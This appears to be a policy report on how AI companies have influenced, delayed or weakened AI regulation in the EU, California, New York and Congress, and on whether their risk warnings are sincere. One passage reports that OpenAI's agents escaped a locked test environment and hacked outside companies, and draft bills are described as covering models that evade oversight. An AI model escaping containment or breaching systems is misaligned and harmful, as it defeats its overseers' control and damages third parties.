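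The evidence of delay is much stronger for the high-risk rules. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already covered, such as medical devices. On 3 July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled it out the next day, but in November the Commission proposed a postponement in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied. They delayed the rules by 16 months for most high-risk uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for the products, to 2 August 2028.

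The Act's timetable slipped within months of the companies' request because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready, a reason the companies had given. Europe's standards bodies had indeed missed their April 2025 deadline, and many governments had yet to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Companies could have complied without the standards, but they would have had to work out for themselves what the law required. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had impressed the Commission, also called for a pause.

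Some postponement would therefore probably have come without the letter. But industry also helped write the late standards. People from companies and consultancies made up more than half of the committee, according to a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, though nobody has shown that they worked slowly on purpose. Industry pressure probably accounts for some unknown part of the Omnibus's 16-month delay to the high-risk rules. The Omnibus also tightened the law in one respect, by banning AI apps that make fake nude images.

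### California's two bills

In February 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. A new state office would have supervised them.

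Meta, Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Some of them wanted the federal government to set the rules, and others wanted the state to regulate harmful uses instead of models. In July, Anthropic listed the changes it wanted and wrote that it would support the bill if legislators made them. On 15 August, a committee removed the new office from the bill, dropped criminal penalties for lying to the state, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said publicly that several of the amendments came from Anthropic, which is unusually direct evidence that a company changed a bill.

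The amended bill passed, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest models and so might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. The companies had complained of almost the opposite, that the bill went too far. Several Californian members of Congress and some university researchers who feared for open-source work also opposed the bill, with no obvious commercial motive. Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills that month, so he was not against regulating AI in general. Still, most of the organised pressure for a veto came from companies and investors, and without their opposition he would have had much less reason to reject a popular bill from his own party.

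Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, favoured public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed it closely. The group was not wholly independent of the earlier dispute, because one of its three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, runs an AI company and had publicly opposed SB 1047. Weeks before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits, which developers had opposed in other bills. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

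California's rules took effect in January 2026 under SB 53, a year later than they would have under SB 1047, and they were lighter. Company pressure probably contributed to both the delay and the lighter rules, although the advisers might have recommended a disclosure law anyway. The extra year also gave SB 53 a firmer basis in expert advice.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by large majorities in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it for the rest of the year, and the super PAC network Leading the Future made Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, its first target. Hochul proposed replacing much of the text with wording from California's AI law. In December she signed the original bill after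 legislators agreed to pass her changes in 2026.

The table compares the four texts. Where a row gives two fines, the second is for repeat violations.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars release of unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
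| Maximum fine | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of computing power for training | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | January 2025 | January 2026 | 90 days after signature | January 2027 |

New York provides a cleaner comparison than California because both chambers had approved a stricter version before the governor changed it. The amendments cut the fines by 90%, removed the ban on risky releases and delayed the start from about March 2026 to January 2027.

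Hochul had other reasons for the changes. She presented the law as a common standard with California, and New York governors often sign bills on condition that legislators amend them later. The president had also signed an order against state AI laws the week before. But the companies had been asking for a common standard, and they had opposed the bar on risky releases in both states. The law was changed and delayed by about nine months, and the companies probably had a substantial part in this. They did not get everything they wanted, because New York kept its 72-hour deadline and created an office to oversee developers, which California's law lacks.

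### The attempts to override state laws

When the White House invited comments on its AI plan in March 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI bills, of which it counted 781, and offered to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return. Google asked for a federal law to prevent a patchwork of state laws. In May, the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill.

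Members of both parties opposed the bar, including 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senators tried to compromise on a five-year version, but the deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because the bar's leading supporter, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clear the bar would fail. By November, Republicans were circulating similar language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but they could not get it into the annual defence bill.

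On 11 December, in an executive order, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money. Birhane and colleagues describe it as an order "banning state-level AI regulations", which overstates it because an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state's statute.

The companies' best chance of preemption came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office listed some of the affected laws, including a California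 law that requires developers to summarise their training data, part of another on watermarks, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Her office said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws, but Roll Call noted that the text does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

The sponsors used some of the same arguments as the industry. Representative Erin Houchin warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in Representative Jay Obernolte's official announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Shared arguments are weak evidence of influence, because legislators can reach them on their own.

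The draft would not have suited a company that wanted no rules. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and how they handle the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. California's SB 53, which the draft would displace, uses the same revenue and harm thresholds, so it seems to have served as the draft's model. The federal fines would be heavier, at up to $1 million a day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft also provides for incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent organisations to verify compliance. State attorneys general would help enforce the rules.

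Brad Carson, who also leads the rival super PAC network Public First, objected that the draft turned a floor for state law into a ceiling. Another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said that this did not justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards. Their main worry was that a state could not respond to a new danger in model development until the three years were up. Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), so it seems unlikely that companies dictated the text.

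The White House was wary of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). By mid-September a law before the midterms was very unlikely, though a few senators were still trying, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI developers but unlikely to do so quickly. Democrats then won both houses. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, pointed out that any bill would still have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, and welcomed the prospect that this would lead to a modest law.

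As of early December 2026, the campaign for preemption had so far failed. Congress had neither overridden the state laws nor set a federal standard in their place, and the proposed freeze had shrunk from ten years to three. The campaign's indirect effects are harder to judge, but the threat of federal action may have made some states more cautious.

It is unclear whether industry pressure has delayed federal AI safety rules. The many points at which a bill can fail in Congress once protected cigarette makers, but they now hinder AI companies that want a federal law to override state laws, known as preemption. They also hold up federal safety requirements. Opponents of preemption are responsible for part of that delay because they resist bills that combine it with safety requirements, though they may be right to do so if a weak national law would be hard to strengthen later.

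### What systematic studies have measured

Several research teams have studied industry influence on AI policy more systematically, but none has measured whether it changed a law. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in January and February 2024, before most of the American disputes above. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most still did not think that companies had captured US policy, although many worried about how much influence companies had.

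The experts also disagreed about what regulation is for. They named 14 goals, and only one, preventing harm, came up in most of the interviews. This makes it hard to apply Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires an account of the public interest before an accusation of capture. Dropping audits to save developers money might look like capture to someone who cares most about safety and like good policy to someone who cares most about innovation.

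The interviews are more useful for understanding what form industry influence might take. Most of the experts were more afraid of weak rules or none than of leading companies seeking strict licensing to keep out smaller rivals, which is a common suspicion. In 15 interviews they said that companies shape which issues policymakers discuss, and in 13 they mentioned direct advocacy. The outcomes in California and New York fit the experts' fear better than the common suspicion, since companies there mostly pushed for lighter duties.

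In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, where technology executives were the largest group of witnesses. Leach found three ideas in both the executives' testimony and the senators' remarks: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American leadership in it serves the nation's values. In the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. In the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's uses without that caveat.

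This example supports Leach's view that senators took up the industry's claims, but others don't. Leach pairs an Nvidia executive's remark that the AI genie was out of the bottle with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker. Booker spoke in the first hearing and the executive in the third, so Booker cannot have got the phrase from that testimony. Belief in AI's promise also did not prevent proposals for strict rules. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body should license the makers of advanced AI, but Congress has not adopted the idea. The hearings show which ideas executives and senators shared, but finding out what difference those ideas made would require comparing the hearings with the bills that followed.

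Businesses also try to influence regulation through written comments to federal agencies. Tran and colleagues found that other organisations cite 1.7 to 2.4 times as much evidence in their comments as businesses do. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. But trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may leave the formal arguments to their associations.

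Commenters who cite less evidence may still have as much influence as others. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final federal rules. Tran's team could not test this for AI because many of the 40 consultations have not led to any regulation. Companies can also use consultations to make requests that need little evidence, as OpenAI did when it sought relief from state laws.

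Birhane and colleagues made the broadest attempt to list the methods of influence. They identified 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, private meetings and funding research, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection shared among researchers, and 75 were Reuters reports from the periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the AI Act. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms. Forty-nine articles contained an argument that the team thought served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

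The count of 249 doesn't mean that industry captured policy in 249 cases. Birhane and colleagues say that their study doesn't measure how far capture occurs or whether the mechanisms affect regulation, although they still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Their list includes breaking existing laws on copyright or privacy, which may harm the public without changing any rule. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, much of the list is attempted influence or another kind of misconduct.

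The numbers also depend heavily on who chose the articles and who read them. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' own collection but in 3 percent of the Reuters reports. Two people read each article separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which is reasonable, but another team might well settle them differently. Like the lists of tobacco tactics, the study provides little evidence of how often the tactics work.

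Researchers could come closer to measuring industry influence on the AI Act by comparing its drafts with company submissions, as Costa and colleagues did for the EU's tobacco directive. They would first have to choose either the Commission's 2021 proposal or the Parliament's 2023 text as the starting point, and their findings on general-purpose models would depend largely on that choice.

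## AI companies' own warnings about AI risk

Several AI companies have now done roughly what no cigarette company did in the 1950s, which was to tell Congress that its product might be catastrophic and ask for limits on it. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier AI published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller developers (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They gave up little by signing, because the letter did not ask anyone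 to slow down yet.

The requests soon became more specific. In September the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
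- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much stronger model to improve its next one.
- The government could block models that pass set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on the same day OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass people.

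Other companies and investors reject such warnings. Marc Andreessen, whose firm helps to fund the super PAC network Leading the Future, argued in a 2023 essay that it was a category error to think AI would decide to kill humanity. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

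### Warnings as honest advice

One view is that the companies' warnings are sincere, and that regulators should listen because developers see the dangers first. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejected the suspicion that Amodei was stoking fear to protect Anthropic's market position. Ojha saw him as someone close to the technology who felt obliged to describe what was coming.

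Some evidence predates any commercial motive. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. In a private 2015 email, made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. The email matches what Altman was saying in public about the danger, whereas the tobacco companies' private papers contradicted their public statements. It also shows that a person can sincerely fear AI and still strongly want to build it before anyone else.

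Recent events also give the warnings some support. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company inventing a danger for publicity would be unlikely to choose an example that exposed it to lawsuits. Many academic researchers with no stake in the companies have also warned of catastrophe, though others dispute the risk. By contrast, independent scientists in the 1950s contradicted the tobacco industry.

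A more demanding test is whether companies make sacrifices before any law requires them. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate the effects. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer slowdown.

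| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimated that the training delay would have an effect of two or three days. These are median estimates from wide ranges, and they assume that AI will soon automate its own research. Even so, they suggest that the 14-day wait is a real but modest sacrifice and that the postponed training run is mostly symbolic. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading in a volatile stock is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that shareholders expected the plan to hurt the company.

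### Warnings as a way to shut out rivals

Sacks has argued since 2025 that Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules that protect it from smaller competitors. Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that when the companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks replied that they could slow down without anyone's permission. He would rather rely on product liability, under which injured people sue the maker, than on government approvals, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. In December Sacks called Amodei's latest plan regulatory capture. The worry extends beyond the right. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

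The argument that AI companies don't need permission to slow down is weaker than it sounds, because a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to those that don't. Each may therefore want a limit that none will adopt by itself. Cigarette companies had the same problem with television advertising in 1969. The ban that ended this competition also suited them, which is a reason to scrutinise the AI companies' request for regulation.

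Sacks is on firmer ground about thresholds. In October 2026 he objected that a draft bill written by Anthropic treated any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as frontier AI, and so would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A rough calculation supports him. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40 percent of that:

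10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, this costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. California's threshold in SB 53 is ten times higher. Ball (2025) argues more generally in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed line drawn at today's frontier will later cover small firms that may be unable to comply. Ball would regulate the leading companies as a whole instead of individual models.

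Legislators can also solve the problem with a revenue test, like the $500 million floor in the House draft of June 2026. In July 2025, Anthropic itself proposed exempting smaller developers and gave a cut-off of around $100 million in annual revenue as one example. A company that mainly wanted to burden start-ups would have had no reason to propose this. The low compute threshold in its later draft therefore suggests careless drafting or a change of mind more than a steady plan to exclude rivals.

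### Warnings as a distraction

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives have reversed the tobacco industry's method. Cigarette makers asked for more evidence of a present harm, while AI companies talk about a future one. In Kayser-Bril's view, warnings of extinction make discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggest that only the developers can control what they have built. Kayser-Bril notes that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry's extinction warning in September 2023, praised American companies' voluntary rules moments later, and afterwards pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

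The sequence is broadly accurate but supports less than Kayser-Bril claims. He points out that executives who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium did not observe one, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind never signed it. Warnings about advanced AI also came before the EU added binding duties for the most powerful models to the AI Act, whose 2021 proposal had none. But those duties began on time, while the EU postponed its rules on present uses such as hiring. This is what one would expect if concern about catastrophe were drawing attention away from everyday harm, although missing technical standards are a simpler explanation for the delay.

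*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public less concerned about AI's present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, or stressed its benefits. People were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with. The headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about harms such as bias and misinformation.

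This is good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings make the public forget present harms, at least over the length of a survey. It doesn't show whether the warnings distract governments, because a committee has limited time for hearings even if people can worry about both at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and leaves open whether the warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding and choice of experts. Some critics say that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that the success of ChatGPT could have caused both.

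In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make a related criticism of safety work itself, arguing that companies use technical safeguards to steer governments towards voluntary standards. They use the law professor Tim Wu's distinction between technology that avoids existing law and technology that helps to shape future law. Their main example of the second kind is the safety evaluation, a test of whether a model has dangerous abilities. Companies make "if-then" commitments, promising stronger safeguards if a model crosses a set threshold in these tests. Anthropic describes its evaluations as providing "strong evidence" about a model's abilities. Yet Amodei told California in 2024 that because the science was so young, lawmakers should not legislate "too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023. Yew and Judge conclude that the companies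 present the tests as rigorous enough to justify self-governance but too immature to support binding law.

Both statements can be true, since a company can revise its own policy within weeks and a legislature cannot revise a statute so easily. Yew and Judge also accept that the techniques may protect people. Their account implies that companies will keep asking for voluntary rules. Amodei's November proposal does not fit, because it includes compulsory tests by licensed examiners. The bill that Anthropic had circulated a month earlier fits much better.

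### What Anthropic offered Congress

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). On 16 October Politico published details of a confidential bill that the company's representatives had been showing to lawmakers. An Anthropic spokesperson described the bill as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

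Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared Anthropic's bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July from their June draft. Hashim found Anthropic's bill stronger on security and escaped models, but weaker overall. It would override much the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act, but it set no standards for evaluators and did not let the Commerce Department set any. It would also make a dangerous model hard to stop, because the department would have to persuade a federal court that gave no special weight to its judgement. Safety campaigners objected strongly. Anthropic's head of federal affairs then said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

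The essay of 30 November reads quite differently. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling".

| | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Evaluators who register themselves, and whom developers may pay | Agencies or organisations they license |
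| When the government can stop a model | If a court finds an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | If the risk to the public is unacceptable, after a defined administrative process |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Free to go further in most areas |

There are two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic may have asked for a lenient law in private and a strict one in public, and changed its position only when the leak embarrassed it. Or it may have been protecting itself against a hostile administration. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use, so the company had good reason to want a court between itself and the executive branch. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks Anthropic feared rules enforced against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules on everyone.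 Whatever the explanation, the draft is better evidence than the essay of the terms Anthropic would have accepted, because the company expected lawmakers to act on the draft and did not expect the public to read it.

The contrast is sharper at OpenAI. Brockman signed the November memo, which warned that an AI far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. A year earlier, he and his wife had been among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a network that later campaigned against Alex Bores. He may have changed his mind during 2026, but the memo would carry more weight if he also funded candidates who wanted limits on AI.

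### Who would bear the cost

Most of the cost of a waiting period would fall on the leading developers, since they have the strongest models to hold back. That counts against the idea that the plan is chiefly a barrier to newcomers. Audits and paperwork would burden smaller companies more, because much of the cost is the same for a company of any size. A $10 million annual bill would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year and 10 percent for one that takes in $100 million.

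Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, could face the heaviest burden whatever their size. Ball points out that they often cannot monitor how people use their models, and that users can remove the safeguards. A duty to monitor use or keep safeguards in place would amount to a ban for some of them. Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 industry letter defending open-weight models, according to Willison (2026), although it says it has never sought a ban. Amodei also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. That would protect Anthropic's investment as well as American security.

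If the tests are weak, the public suffers the consequences. Yew and Judge compare evaluators paid by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies that had an incentive to rate banks' bonds generously because the banks paid them. Anthropic's draft forbade payments that depended on the results, but a company could still choose its evaluator.

Reactor makers obtained a cap on their liability for accidents in 1957 by stressing how large the damages might be, which shows how an industry can benefit from the prospect of catastrophe. Ball proposes a milder exchange, in which AI developers who accept private certification gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Amodei rejected that kind of exchange in November, writing that complying with a new law should not shield companies from liability.

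### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A company can believe its warnings and still prefer rules that suit it, as Monsanto's request for regulation and Philip Morris's support for the 2009 tobacco law suggest. General statements therefore reveal little. Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it is much easier to endorse a slower pace than to defend any particular mechanism for it.

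| Observation | What it would support | Available by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages that contradict public warnings | Market protection or distraction | Only scattered emails from lawsuits |
| A costly restraint that a company keeps while rivals ignore it | Sincerity | Too early: Anthropic has only just adopted its 14-day wait |
| A company opposing exemptions for small developers | Market protection | Mixed: Anthropic suggested exemptions in 2025, then a low compute line in 2026 |
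| Lawmakers giving less time or money to present harms after extinction warnings | Distraction | No known study has measured it |
| Support for a binding bill that would cost the company money, when the bill could pass | Sincerity | Not yet at federal level |

Congress will soon offer a chance to observe the last of these. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and each company will have to decide which clauses to support.

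## Signs that a campaign is delaying or weakening AI rules

Technology companies fund academic research, give money to newsrooms and help pay for fellows who work in congressional offices. *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* (Jones and Sunderland, 2025) traces these methods to older industries. The fellowships are one of its examples, but many of them were funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also been a leading funder of groups seeking stricter AI rules. When both sides of a dispute use a method, one cannot tell from its use which side is misleading people, an objection Snowdon raised to the research on tobacco tactics.

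A useful sign must turn up more often when a campaign distorts policy, by hiding or misstating what officials and voters need to know, than when a company argues its case openly. Bayes' rule gives the strength of a sign:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if the campaign distorts policy ÷ chance of the sign if it does not)

In an example with invented percentages, an observer thinks there is a 25 percent chance (odds of 1 to 3) that a campaign is distorting policy. If 95 percent of distorting campaigns and 90 percent of honest ones involve lobbying, evidence of lobbying raises the estimate only to 26 percent. If private risk assessments that contradict a company's public claims come to light in 40 percent of distorting campaigns and 2 percent of honest ones, finding them multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the estimate to 87 percent. Searching and finding none lowers it to 17 percent.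 If nobody has been able to search, the estimate should stay at 25 percent, which is why "absent" and "unknown" should be recorded separately.

The table applies eight signs to AI as of early December 2026. "Present" means the sign has occurred, whether or not it changed a rule.

| Sign | What to measure, and where | Reading for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Private risk assessments that contradict public claims | Internal test results against published safety reports and testimony, using court papers, whistleblowers and outside evaluators | Unknown |
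| Hidden funding of seemingly independent voices | Share of spending with a traceable original donor, using election filings, tax returns and advertising libraries | Present |
| Calls for more evidence from firms that restrict access to it | Companies' comments on proposed rules against their record of granting outside researchers access | Present in 2023 and 2024, unknown since |
| Voluntary codes offered while a binding bill is moving | Dates of pledges against the legislative calendar, and whether signers go on supporting the bill | Present |
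| Support for a weak national law that overrides stronger local ones | Duties, deadlines and fines in the national text against those in the local laws | Present in 2025, mixed in 2026 |
| Legal wording that tracks company drafts | Unusual phrases shared by successive drafts and earlier company submissions | Present in one acknowledged case, otherwise unknown |
| Repeated postponement or underfunded enforcement | Planned against actual start dates, and enforcement staff per regulated company | One postponement in the EU, funding unknown |
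| Legal or personal pressure on critics | Subpoenas and threats to people outside a lawsuit, and how much of each request concerns the case | Present, motive disputed |

### Risk findings and access to evidence

In 1962 a Reynolds chemist privately called the evidence against cigarettes overwhelming, while the industry's trade association was telling the public that the case was weakening. Similarly, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

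No comparable document about the dangers of a frontier AI model is known. Developers have published some unwelcome results. In February 2025 Anthropic said its next model might well need stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons, and in May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. These disclosures weaken a simple comparison with tobacco, but companies may have left other results unpublished.

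In 2025 several Meta whistleblowers said that managers and lawyers had shut down research into harm to children. Jones and Sunderland write that one researcher, uneasy about instructions to avoid evidence of such harm in virtual reality, was told to "swallow that ick". Meta replied that its accusers had used a few examples to create a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies by its virtual reality division since 2022. The allegations concern products other than frontier AI models, which Meta also makes.

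A company's private and public statements can differ innocently, since its scientists disagree and early tests are often wrong. A fair comparison sets what the company publishes against the final assessment its executives received, not against one employee's worried email.

The tobacco companies also asked for more research while their lawyers kept the companies' own findings from the public. In 2023 and 2024, AI developers urged lawmakers not to legislate too soon, while the developers held most of the evidence about their models. Jones and Sunderland cite a Reuters report that reviewers at Google demanded changes to at least three AI papers to avoid casting the company's technology in a negative light.

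There are good reasons for both the caution and the secrecy. Evidence about future models is scarce, and companies have to protect users' conversations and keep thieves from copying their models. An international panel of scientists, quoted in the California report, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may prove useless and late ones may come after the damage. A company's position on rules that would produce evidence, such as incident reporting or access for outside researchers, is therefore a better sign of whether it is trying to delay regulation than its call for more evidence. Amodei expressed support for one such rule, compulsory testing, in November 2026, but it is still unknown whether developers will accept such rules when Congress writes them.

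### Hidden funding and an AI-generated news site

In 2013 the Grocery Manufacturers Association listed itself as the source of money that food companies had given to fight a labelling law. Donors to nonprofits on both sides of AI politics can also stay anonymous.

Koltai's (2026) analysis for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, covered more than 300 online video advertising campaigns. Leading the Future funded one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Super PACs funded by Public First Action, the group Anthropic supports, also changed their stance on President Trump to suit the audience. Federal filings show who gave to Leading the Future, but not who gave to Public First Action.

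Anonymous giving is legal, and donors may reasonably fear harassment. American political groups also commonly disguise who is behind their messages. *To persuade voters, campaigns and PACs make their own news brands* (Tharp, 2026) reports that the Senate Republicans' main super PAC and an affiliated group spent more than $1.3 million in 90 days on Facebook attacks through pages posing as news outlets, and that groups on both sides use such brands. *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* (The Markup, 2026) describes the California Courier, a site that borrowed an established newspaper's name and did not disclose its apparent Republican ties.

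An undisclosed payment to someone viewers take to be independent is a stronger sign than an anonymous donation, because it hides the fact that the message is an advertisement. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) summarises a 2026 WIRED report that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, had used outside firms to cultivate "left-of-center" influencers on TikTok and Instagram, who did not disclose the sponsorship. The Tech Oversight Project is hostile to Leading the Future, but the reporting is WIRED's.

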